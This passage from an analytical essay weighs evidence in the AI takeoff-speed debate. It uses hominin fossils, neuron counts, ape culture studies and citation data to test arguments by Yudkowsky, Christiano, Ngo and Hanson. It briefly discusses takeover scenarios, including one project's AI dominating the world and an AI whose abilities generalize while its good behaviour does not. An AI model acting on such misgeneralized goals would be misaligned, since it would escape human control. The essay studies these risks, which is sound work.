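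Ngo thought chimpanzees have good memories and social skills but lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He considered three explanations.

| Why other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate that it is the main reason | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until other mental skills are near human level | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly even with steady effort |
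| Culture would be useful, but evolution does not select for it directly | 45% | Christiano's reply holds |
| Cultural skills are too complex to acquire without those other skills | 15% | Some abilities could arrive quickly once others are in place |

For the first explanation, he cited work by Lewis and Laland on how long a skill survives as one learner copies it from another. If each learner gets it right 90% of the time, the skill lasts about ten attempts at copying. At 95% it lasts about twenty. The arithmetic is the same as for neutrons in a pile below critical size, where small gains near the threshold have large effects. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed this was a good point but thought accurate copying mattered more when one skill builds on another.

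The second explanation fits the fact that language needs a speaker and a listener who can trust each other. Selection on individuals may therefore do little to encourage language. But chimpanzees and other animals do help one another, perhaps because helping began among relatives. If early culture was even more useful, it's hard to see why it didn't spread the same way. Ngo still rated the second explanation highest because he found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

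Ngo's second question was about researchers, who can overlook a powerful idea for years. They largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Computing power can grow in the meantime. If insights and computing power can substitute for each other, that growth smooths progress. If each makes the other more valuable, a late idea produces a bigger jump because there is more hardware to exploit it. Ngo leaned towards the second possibility for recent AI but was very uncertain.

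Ngo also doubted that developers can aim for usefulness directly. They may train a system on whatever they can measure and hope that its skills carry over, as with GPT-3, which learned by predicting text. Christiano had granted that the target can shift within a single training run, but said this didn't happen in the field as a whole. That is a strong answer as long as companies choose what to build next by how useful the last system was. Ngo suspected that it would weaken as systems generalize in ways their makers don't understand. On the other side, he noted that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, whereas an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive.

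### Objections to Ngo's test

One reader combined Ngo's estimates and wondered why he had moved only slightly towards Yudkowsky. If Christiano's reply requires both answers to be yes, it has about a 15% chance of holding (50% × 30%). This assumes that the answers are independent, but Ngo thought they were closely related. Ngo also said that he was by then criticizing a rebuttal of evidence for an argument. With each such step, he became less sure that the discussion was still relevant to takeoff.

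Others drew the opposite conclusion from the first question. If a simple change can turn an ape into a builder of civilizations, perhaps a simple change can do the same for a neural network. Ngo explained that "simple" meant achievable with perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for early culture. If that much selection would have been enough, evolution had missed an opportunity, as Christiano claimed.

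Rohin Shah objected that this made evolution sound like an incompetent designer, when the argument is about what selection rewarded. He gave the example of a student who spends years on physics and then needs abstract algebra for a research problem. She learns it much faster than a beginner would, so a graph of her algebra skill shows a jump. The jump appears because she had not been trying to learn algebra before, not because she had been learning it badly. Even if AI researchers were no better at searching than evolution, Shah would expect smooth progress as long as they kept choosing systems for usefulness.

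Ngo then proposed a thought experiment in which breeders spend millions of years selecting monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization, and asked whether the monkeys would get there more smoothly than our ancestors did. Christiano's argument implies that they would. Shah agreed, at least if the breeders also rewarded early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly the other way. The answer depends on whether useful intermediate steps exist. If they do, steady selection should produce them, but if they don't, progress won't be smooth even when the breeders select for the right target.

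### Culture as the explanation

The *cultural intelligence hypothesis* in psychology holds that humans outperform other apes mainly because they are better at learning from one another. A LessWrong essay used it against the argument for an abrupt takeoff, citing research in which young children and chimpanzees did about equally well on working memory and simple physical problems, but the children were far better at imitation and other cultural skills. Children who grow up without human company do not develop impressive abilities. Humans also had little more control over the world than other animals until they had accumulated a lot of shared knowledge.

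On this account, chimpanzees had little culture to learn from, so selection did little to improve their ability to learn from it, and without that ability they did not accumulate culture. Humans escaped this cycle, and each improvement then made the next more valuable.

Unlike our ancestors, language models start with an enormous stock of human knowledge already on the internet. Developers have rewarded the ability to use this knowledge from the beginning, and the stock will grow fairly slowly until AI systems add much to it themselves. The author therefore expected no sudden change like the one in our ancestors, but conceded that the ability to use this knowledge could improve abruptly.

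The qualification about AI adding to the stock of knowledge matters most for takeoff. Once AI systems make many of the discoveries and copy them to one another, they could begin to accumulate knowledge themselves, much faster than we do. One commenter thought that people had language and abstract thought for perhaps 100,000 years before agriculture and denser settlement set off rapid growth. Some new source of data might set off similar growth in AI. The cultural explanation therefore weakens the claim that AI will jump to human level, but it is much weaker evidence against rapid growth afterwards.

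### What would have to carry over to AI

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the evolutionary argument needed much more work. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he named it as one of the main reasons people expect an abrupt jump from AI with modest effects to a system that matches humans across the board. Yet he knew of no piece longer than a page that used human evolution to argue for such a jump or examined the scientific literature on it.

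Yudkowsky's 2013 paper spends about ten pages on evolution, but it deals mostly with how AI could improve itself. Garfinkel was asking about the earlier step, from limited systems to a human-like one, so his complaint is largely fair. Without a detailed case for a jump, he relied on the history of technology, where progress has usually been gradual, and put the chance of a very large jump below 10%. Some people told him that he was penalizing an argument for not having been written up. He said that a careful account of what happened in human evolution, matched point by point with AI development, would do most to change his mind.

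Such an account would first have to show that the decisive change was in the individual brain. If the change was mainly the start of cultural accumulation, AI systems already get much of the benefit from the text they train on. The account would also have to explain why partial versions of the change would be of little use, because developers would otherwise build and sell those versions first.

Developers would also have to miss the change until they had enough computing power to exploit it at once, as Ngo feared. If they found it early, on small machines, it would first appear in a weak system and improve from there. Yudkowsky's argument from the existence of humans establishes none of these conditions, though Ngo's examples make it believable that developers could overlook such a change.

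### The sharp left turn and its critics

In 2022 Nate Soares used human evolution as the central analogy in a broader warning on LessWrong. He expected that some AI would eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in each, and pointed out that humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He called this moment a "sharp left turn" because he expected the AI's abilities to carry over to new situations but not its good behaviour. He compared this to evolution selecting our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet producing people who use contraception.

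Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump depended on the fact that almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes them slowly. Humans began to pass on part of what they learned through culture, so the results of learning, a much faster process, started to accumulate. Pope saw no equivalent in AI, because training stores what a network learns in the network itself, leaving no similar loss for a breakthrough to remove.

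This is a good reason not to expect AI to make the same jump from the same cause. But a language model usually loses what it works out during a conversation unless someone stores it or uses it in later training. A much better way of keeping such lessons could remove a bottleneck a little like the one Pope described, though developers have an obvious incentive to improve retention step by step. A reader also pointed out that human societies accelerated again after the invention of agriculture, when people already had culture, so Pope's explanation covers only part of the record.

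*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* questions whether the bottleneck was ever so strict. Our ancestors may already have had ways of passing on knowledge and used them as much as was worthwhile. Some other change could then have made learning more valuable, and people would have become better learners in response. One possibility is that each idea began to spread, on average, to more than one new mind, so that ideas could multiply and evolve in their own right. This threshold is like a multiplication factor of 1 in a reactor.

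If that account is right, the human ability to learn from others may be a result of the change rather than its cause. Critics of Pope's story added that fire, which made food easier to digest, and easier cooperation could also have mattered. Genes then kept evolving for about ten thousand generations in groups that culture had already reshaped, so it is hard to tell from living humans which change came first.

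## Chimps and humans: what the biological record shows

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander summarized Yudkowsky's case by writing that the step from chimpanzee to human "suddenly" brought tool use, language, abstract thought, mathematics and spaceships. Fossil skulls, brain cell counts, genomes and ancient tools can be used to check that description and several other factual claims the debaters made in passing.

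### Seven million years of skulls

Brains don't fossilize, but the inside of a skull shows how large the brain was. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, 2023) lists average volumes for about twenty kinds of *hominin*, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Living chimpanzees average 405 ml.

| Hominin | Approximate dates | Average brain volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
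| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 million years ago | 300–350 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million years ago | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (East Africa) | 2–1.5 million years ago | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 years ago | 959 ml | 15 |
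| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 45,000–12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | | 1,330 ml | Over 500 |

For about the first four million years after the split, hominin brains stayed roughly the size of a chimpanzee's. Almost all the growth came in the last three million years, less than half of the seven million years that the debaters had in mind. Even so, no hominin in the table had a brain twice as large as the one above it. The gap between living apes and people looks empty because every species in between is extinct.

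Palaeontologists disagree about whether brains grew gradually within each species or jumped when a new species appeared. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, examined this with 285 skulls. The age, species and body weight of many fossils are uncertain, so the team built 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees, and ran their models on all of them. They found that within a species, later individuals had larger brains for their body size than earlier ones. Between species, neither time nor the number of times a lineage had split made a significant difference once the models accounted for body size. Growth was faster in recent species and fastest in Neanderthals. They concluded that their results contradict the older view that brains grew in short bursts followed by long periods without change.

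Tattersall had argued the opposite a year earlier. He thought most increases in brain size coincided with the arrival of a new species, and he saw no growth in East Africa between about two million and 900,000 years ago. The clearest trend he found within one lineage was in Java, where the average rose from 917 ml to 1,148 ml, but that trend weakens if the latest Javanese fossils belong to a separate species. He also complained that his colleagues sorted fossils into too few species, which can make stepwise growth look gradual.

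Püschel and colleagues ran the more systematic test. They repeated the analysis with other classifications, including one that merged *Homo ergaster* with *Homo erectus*, and the result held. But 184 of their skulls had no matching body weight, so they drew random values from a plausible range. If the fossils contain many unrecognized species, as Tattersall suspects, some of the growth they counted as within species could have been between species.

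The choice between these accounts matters less for the takeoff argument than it might seem. Tattersall's steps are hundreds of thousands of years apart, and brains grew by less than half from *Homo ergaster* to *Homo heidelbergensis*. The growth did speed up, as Miller, Barton and Nunn also found in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution* (2019). That fits Yudkowsky's 2013 inference that the benefit of extra brain tissue was rising, but it also fits a feedback between brains and culture, which Püschel and colleagues mention as a possible cause.

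### Counting neurons

Alexander wrote that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. He called the first increase "pretty boring" but said the second unlocked enough abilities to conquer the world.

Most modern brain cell counts use a method from the laboratory of the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. Researchers dissolve brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei and count a sample under a microscope to estimate the total. Each cell has one nucleus, so this is also the number of cells.

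| | Macaque | Chimpanzee | Human | Macaque to chimpanzee | Chimpanzee to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 6.4 billion | 28 billion | 86 billion | 4.4 times | 3.1 times |
| Cerebral cortex | 1–3 billion | 7.4 billion | 16 billion | 2.5–7 times | 2.2 times |

Alexander was right about the step from monkey to chimpanzee, but his figure for the step to humans was somewhat high. The whole-brain figure for macaques comes from *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. The chimpanzee's 28 billion is predicted from brain size, and Herculano-Houzel (2013) reports it alongside the human count in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution*. The chimpanzee cortex figure is based on an actual count. In *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016) found 3.7 billion neurons in half of one animal's cortex,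 which the table doubles.

The human figures are uncertain too. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, cites three studies that found averages of 10 billion to 21 billion neurons in the human cortex, with individuals in each study differing by a factor of two or more. Those averages are 1.4 to 2.8 times the chimpanzee figure. For the whole brain, Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questioned whether anyone knows the number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended that estimate.

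The number of neurons in the cortex is probably the better comparison. An African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. Its cortex is twice the size of ours and has about a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel concluded in a MIRI interview, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (Muehlhauser, 2014), that the number of neurons in the cortex is what limits an animal's mental abilities. If so, we differ from chimpanzees by only a doubling of cortical neurons, and Yudkowsky's contrast between a small change in the brain and a huge change in achievement is sharper than Alexander made it.

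Her work also bears on Yudkowsky's suggestion to Cotra that our ancestors did not simply grow more of the same brain. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons get bigger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent with a 1.5 kg brain would have about 12 billion neurons. Humans have 86 billion, almost exactly what the rule for primates implies. Our ancestors therefore did grow more of the same brain in the number and density of its cells.

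But cell counts can't show how the neurons connect. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that the prefrontal region, which handles planning, holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and in other primates. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) measured volume instead, and found that the prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter was 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and the share of the white matter beneath it was 1.7 times as large. White matter consists of the long fibres that join regions together, so the wiring may have changed while the proportions of neurons stayed the same.

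Food may also have limited brain size. A brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, so Herculano-Houzel estimates that the 60 billion more neurons we have than an ape-sized ancestor need an extra 360 kilocalories a day. She proposes that cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and easier to digest, supplied the energy for much of the brain growth after *Homo erectus*. If she is right, part of that growth depended on a change in diet and not on any improvement in the brain's design.

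### How small was the genetic change?

The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, a little over 1% of the DNA that lines up between them. Complete ape genomes published in 2025 show that more than a tenth of the sequence doesn't line up, and much of that is repetitive. Roughly half of the single-letter changes arose on the chimpanzee side, and most of the rest probably have no effect, so neither percentage measures how different the two minds are.

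A larger brain may take very few changes. The cells that produce neurons first multiply by splitting in two, so one more round of splitting doubles their number. Tripling the number of neurons would take between one and two extra rounds. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation that lengthen this early period of growth may account for much of the difference in brain size.

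Researchers have tested some candidate genes directly. *ARHGAP11B*, which chimpanzees lack, arose about five million years ago when part of an older gene was copied. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put it into mouse embryos, which then made more of the cells that produce neurons, and some of the mice developed folds in a normally smooth cortex. In 2020 Huttner's group and Japanese colleagues found that it enlarged the cortex of marmoset fetuses. Part of the gene's effect depends on a later change to a single DNA letter. But the copying happened some two million years before brain size began to increase in the fossil record, so it was not enough by itself to cause the increase.

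A 2022 study proposed that a change of one amino acid in another gene, *TKTL1*, helps explain why modern humans make more neurons than Neanderthals did. Critics soon pointed out that some living people carry the older version.

This evidence supports the weaker form of Yudkowsky's claim, that a small number of genetic changes can greatly enlarge a primate brain. Nobody has shown that a similarly small number accounts for language or scientific reasoning. The fossils suggest many changes spread over at least 100,000 generations.

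### Old tools and late symbols

The first stone tools are older than the first large brains. Tattersall dates them to before 2.8 million years ago and credits one or more species of australopith, the small-brained hominins that preceded *Homo*. Their brains did not grow afterwards. Handaxes appeared between 1.78 and 1.6 million years ago, and for the next million years people mostly refined them. Throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters came with *Homo heidelbergensis*. Abilities that Alexander listed as one sudden package therefore arrived hundreds of thousands or millions of years apart.

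Brain size is also a poor guide to what a species could make. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of only about 430 ml, yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with sophisticated tools.

Archaeologists have argued longest about the last step, to what they call modern behaviour: art, ornaments, varied tools and long-distance exchange. Richard Klein of Stanford University has argued that it appeared quite suddenly about 50,000 years ago, perhaps because a mutation changed the brain and made fully modern language possible. His evidence is the abundance of art, beads and new tools after that date, especially in Europe. The mutation he proposes would be close to a missing piece, as the takeoff debate uses the term.

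In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in a paper called "The Revolution That Wasn't". They found that the parts of the package appeared in Africa at different places and times, many of them tens of thousands of years before 50,000 years ago. The change in Europe looks sudden because people arrived there with habits they had developed elsewhere. Later finds have supported their case, including engraved ochre and shell beads about 75,000 years old from Blombos Cave in South Africa, and beads from Morocco roughly twice as old. Klein's side answers that the early African finds are scattered and that only the later ones form a regular pattern.

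Genetic evidence also counts against the idea that language came from a single late mutation. Some African populations began to separate from the rest well over 100,000 years ago, and all of their living descendants have full language. Neanderthals had the same two distinctive changes as modern humans in *FOXP2*, a gene once thought to have changed recently and helped make speech possible.

Tattersall offers a third possibility. He believes that the brain of *Homo sapiens* was ready for symbolic thought when the species appeared, at least 230,000 years ago, but that people only began to think symbolically around 100,000 years ago, when they invented language. He compares this to birds, which had feathers long before they flew. Brains later shrank by about 11%, from 1,499 ml to 1,330 ml. (Tattersall gives 12.7%, which is the difference as a share of the smaller modern brain.) He suspects they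 shrank because symbolic thinking needs less tissue. Other researchers dispute how large the decline was and when it happened.

On any of these accounts, Yudkowsky was right that writing and science needed no new brain. But the delay makes another of his claims harder to defend, that evolution never passed through an animal that generalized 95% as well as we do and had 10% of our impact. Early *Homo sapiens* generalized about as well as we do, and for most of its history the species numbered at most a few million hunter-gatherers. He could reply that those people had to build up their knowledge from almost nothing, whereas an AI can start with ours. That is a fair point, but it concerns culture rather than the structure of the brain.

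### Children, apes and copying

Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published the best-known test of how human and ape minds differ in 2007. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right on tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a working tool. On tasks about other minds, such as following a gaze, understanding a pointing hand or copying a solution, the children got about 74% right and both kinds of ape about 35%.

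Critics objected that the comparison was uneven, because the experimenters were human and the apes had grown up in very different conditions from the children. The comparison also depends on age. In 2014 Victoria Wobber and colleagues, including Herrmann, found that children and apes did equally well on physical tasks at two, but that by four the children were ahead on those too, while the apes had hardly improved. This could be because children use what they learn from others to get better at everything, as the cultural explanation holds, or because human general ability takes longer to develop, and the tests don't distinguish between the two.

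Chimpanzees have traditions of their own. In 1999 Andrew Whiten and colleagues pooled records from long-running field studies in Africa and listed 39 behaviours, including ways of using tools, grooming and courting, that were common in some communities but absent in others for no obvious environmental reason. Ngo's claim in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that chimpanzees "seriously lack" cultural skills is therefore about degree, except for language. He noted that no other animal has even a simple language, including parrots, which can pronounce words.

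A 2024 experiment at a Zambian sanctuary bears more directly on Christiano's reply. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees a box that released peanuts if an animal fetched a ball, held a drawer open and put the ball in. None of them worked out how to use it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned to do it. Chimpanzees can evidently copy something they could not invent, which is a first requirement for accumulating knowledge. This makes it a little more plausible that fairly simple changes would have given them more culture, but nobody has shown which changes would be needed, or how many.

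### Alexander's clock

Alexander's figure of about a year depends on where the evolutionary clock starts, and biology provides no natural place.

| Start of the evolutionary clock | Years ago | AI research equivalent to 7 million years |
|---|---|---|
| First life | 4 billion | 6 weeks |
| Early animals | 500 million | 11 months |
| Common ancestor of the mammals in Herculano-Houzel's comparisons | 90 million | 5 years |
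| First primates | 60 million | 8 years |

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires output to double over four years. There is enough time for this if the count starts with the primates, but not if it starts with early animals.

The other quantities can be adjusted just as easily. Counting only the three million years in which brains grew reduces the 11 months to about 5, and counting only the 100,000 years since symbolic thought began, by Tattersall's dating, reduces them to 5 days. Starting AI's history in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, reduces the 11 months to 7 weeks. The results range from days to years, so the calculation is not evidence for either side.

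Matching by size gives yet another answer. Alexander noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as GPT-2. If parameters counted like neurons, that would equal more than four successive increases as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. But a parameter is closer to a connection between neurons than to a neuron, and the number of connections in a chimpanzee's brain is much less certain than the number of neurons.

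### Which claims hold up

| Claim | Made by | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Human abilities arrived suddenly | Alexander, for Yudkowsky | Wrong on any human timescale; stone tools and symbols are more than two million years apart |
| A modest change to an ape's brain led to a vast range of abilities | Yudkowsky | Right about the size of the change, if the wiring changed as little as the cell counts did |
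| Neurons quadrupled at both steps | Alexander | Right for monkey to chimpanzee; about threefold for chimpanzee to human |
| No animal had nearly our generality and a tenth of our impact | Yudkowsky | Wrong, unless early *Homo sapiens* doesn't count |
| Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or culture | Christiano | Plausible, but fossils and genes can't test it directly |
| Simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at culture | Christiano | Open |
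| The human advantage lies mainly in learning from others | Advocates of the cultural explanation | Fits the tests on two-year-olds; less clear at four |

Yudkowsky's claim that some change inside the individual brain made thought general is the most important one still open. Cell counts, genes and tools are only indirect evidence about it, and researchers cannot give Herrmann's tests to extinct species such as *Homo erectus*.

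## Citations and the size of innovations

Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky's account of human evolution. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he attributed language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear difference in its overall design. He thought most progress works this way, in software as well as in brains, and looked for evidence in how much innovations vary in size.

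In the debate, *lumpiness* meant the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. If AI improves through thousands of small steps spread over many teams, the team with the year's best idea gets slightly ahead, and the others copy the idea or find something as good. A single idea can give a team a decisive lead only if it contributes about as much progress as everything the team's rivals find in the meantime. Hanson called unusual lumpiness the main reason he could understand for expecting one AI system to pull far ahead of the rest.

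### One project against the rest of the world

Hanson narrowed his 2008 objection to Yudkowsky in a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after reading *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He accepted that smarter machines might greatly speed up economic growth. But he doubted the "local explosion", in which a single project has a tiny share of the world's resources and its system, which usually loses to one person, takes over the world within weeks. He asked what would let one project innovate faster than everyone else combined, since they are all trying to innovate too.

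He saw little prospect of an answer, because he thought a broadly capable system needs thousands of good modules, each handling some kind of mental work. He thought a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could not come close to improving that many at once. In nine years of working on AI, he had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. He compared people who expected a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" will involve iron and coal, and who imagines a blacksmith forging an industry by himself.

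Hanson allowed one exception, for copies of human brains running on computers. He thought these could plausibly bring a sudden gain, since a copy that almost works isn't very useful. This is the missing-piece argument, which he accepted where he thought it fitted the facts.

In a conversation published as notes by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson also said that Google's software advances gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. He thought intelligence was probably divided in a similar way, so a key insight in one area would not help an AI in every area. Yudkowsky rejects this in his argument from chimpanzees. Evidence about the size of ordinary innovations can't settle whether intelligence has a common core that one insight could improve.

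Hanson's 2019 essay *How Lumpy AI Services?*, published on Overcoming Bias, distinguishes his own argument about the lumpiness of innovations from a similar argument by the engineer Eric Drexler about the lumpiness of tasks. Drexler had said that advanced AI could take the form of many narrow services, often from different firms, with none broad enough to take over the world. His critics replied that one system doing many tasks may be much more efficient than many systems doing one each. Hanson compared this reply to the old prediction that capitalism would end with a few giant firms. Economists have studied for decades why firms make some things themselves and buy others, and most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson complained that people worried about AI tended to treat such history as irrelevant.

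The distinction matters for takeoff because a single large system could come to dominate even if every improvement to it were small. Data on innovations would not reveal that kind of lump.

Hanson summarized his case in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), writing that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are "each quite rare". If each occurred in one case out of twenty and they were unrelated, all three would coincide in one case out of 8,000. A reader objected that the first two are probably related, since an AI able to improve itself would have broad effects and might also progress in a lump. In that case, multiplying the three rates gives too low a number.

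### Hanson's test

The 2019 essay contains no citation data. Hanson had proposed the test in March 2018, in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky had just cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games, as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should barely change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes vary in size, although two large lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

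The earthquake comparison is awkward because the takeoff debate is about the largest events. Nearly all earthquakes are small, but a handful of the largest release much of the total energy, so someone who knows the full distribution already expects an occasional very large one.

Hanson then said that citation data could change his mind. Researchers cite large advances more than small ones, so a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citations. Citations are about equally unequal in nearly every field. If machine learning's progress had recently become unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually unequal. He expected that they were not, though he did not check the data in the post.

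### The curve

The regularity comes from Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*. They counted citations to articles from 1999 in fields ranging from agricultural economics to nuclear physics. Raw counts differed greatly between fields, with articles with 100 citations about fifty times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. After they divided each article's count by the average for its field and year, the distributions were nearly identical across fields.

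The common curve is close to a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the ratios form a bell curve. The variance of those logarithms determines the curve's width. Radicchi and colleagues found a variance of 1.3 for all fields together, with single fields ranging from 1.0 in microbiology to 1.8 in anesthesiology. The field closest to AI, a branch of computer science called cybernetics, also had a variance of 1.3, based on 704 articles.

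For a lognormal distribution, the variance determines how unequal the citations are. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.14. The top 1% of a standard bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, and the top 1%'s share of citations is the area under that curve beyond 2.33 − 1.14 = 1.19, which is 11.8%.

| Group of articles | Share of citations, variance 1.0 | Variance 1.3 | Variance 1.8 |
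|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Top 1% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Top 10% | 39% | 44% | 52% |
| Bottom half | 16% | 13% | 9% |

The top 1% of articles therefore get almost as many citations as the bottom half. Hanson told AI Impacts that this is "not that lumpy". That was a fair description for his purpose, because a decisive lead would have to come from one idea rather than from the best 1% of ideas combined. In Radicchi and colleagues' data, no single article received more than 5% of the citations in its field and year, and in most of the larger fields the largest share was below 1%.

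Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the analysis on 184 fields and about 750,000 publications, this time including uncited articles. They worked out how many citations, relative to the field average, put an article in the top tenth overall, and counted how many of each field's articles passed that mark. If one curve fit every field, about 10% of each field's articles would have passed, but the share was 7% in crystallography and 14% in the study of paper and wood materials. The share fell outside 9% to 11% in 55 fields, when chance alone would have produced about 13 such fields. They concluded that the claim of one curve for all of science was "not warranted", though many fields were fairly similar. When they left out uncited articles, the number of deviating fields fell to 23 of 176.

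Counting uncited articles raises the top 1%'s share of citations above 12%. In petroleum and aerospace engineering, about two-thirds of articles had no citations after ten years. The top 1% of all articles in such a field are the top 3% of the cited ones, and they receive about 23% of the citations if the cited articles follow the usual curve.

### Patents and profits

Hanson later added, without giving figures, that data on the value of patents might be more relevant than citations, and asked whether patent values were more unequal in computing than elsewhere. Economists have measured the value of inventions in other fields, and it is more concentrated than citations are. F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff (2000) compared eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from firms and universities, and found that the most valuable 10% in each set earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns.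 The equivalent figure for citations is 44%. If returns followed a lognormal distribution and the top 10% earned 93% of them, the top 1% would earn about two-thirds.

This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's statement that most of the value in innovation comes from many small innovations, at least if one counts only patented or licensed inventions. But many small improvements are never patented. Samuel Hollander (1965) studied DuPont's rayon factories and found that minor technical changes accounted for most of the fall in costs. Both results can be true, because a few inventions can earn most of the royalties while factories cut costs through hundreds of adjustments that nobody licenses.

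Profits also measure what one owner earned in one market. An invention worth a thousand times the average can make a company rich without giving it any advantage in other industries, which was Hanson's point about Google.

### Do citations measure progress?

Hanson himself noticed a weakness in inferring lumpiness from citations, which is that citations might follow an advance's rank within its field and not its size. Suppose the best idea of the year in one field makes a machine a hundred times better and the second best makes it 10% better, while in another field the two ideas are worth 50% and 40%. If researchers cite ideas by rank alone, both fields will have the same citation curve. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence before believing it. In the 2019 interview he went a little further, and allowed that lumpiness may vary between fields "in some more fundamental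 sense" that citations don't pick up.

If so, the test can't do what he wanted, because a test that gives the same result in every field can't show that one field is different. More worryingly, Radicchi and colleagues reported that votes for candidates in proportional elections follow nearly the same curve, with a variance of about 1.1, even though candidates are not innovations. In both elections and journals, people direct their attention partly by where others have directed theirs. According to the review in *Science* that Hanson quoted, an article's chance of a new citation grows with the number it already has. The shape of the curve may therefore mostly reflect how people direct their attention.

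Harhoff, Scherer and two colleagues (1999) surveyed the owners of long-lived German patents and found that later patents cited the more valuable ones more often. This supports the idea that citations rise with value, but not that they rise in proportion to it.

A second difficulty is that small ideas can multiply. Suppose one team keeps twenty ideas to itself and each makes its AI 1.3 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, its system is 190 times as efficient as its rivals', though none of the ideas would stand out in a table of citations. Hanson answered this in 2014 by arguing that a project that hides its improvements stops others from building on them but also gives up the revenue from selling them, so it should grow more slowly than the rest of the industry. A reader of Overcoming Bias doubted that citations could capture secret work, since academics write most of the papers and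 companies have strong reasons to keep their best results quiet. That objection has become more important since 2018, as the largest AI companies now publish much less about how they build their models.

### The transformer

The typical spread of a distribution is also a poor guide to its largest member. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer. Earlier language systems mostly used *recurrent* networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which read text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The transformer lets every word draw directly on every other word through a mechanism called attention, so a computer can process a whole passage at once. Nearly every leading language model since has used some version of the transformer.

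"Attention Is All You Need" mostly combined existing techniques. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014, and others had published the paper's shortcut connections and normalization method in 2015 and 2016. The new step was to remove the recurrence. The resulting model, the transformer, scored 28.4 on English–German translation, about two points above the previous best, on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. That looks like an ordinary advance, but the reduction in computing was far larger, and Christiano had counted it as evidence against his own view.

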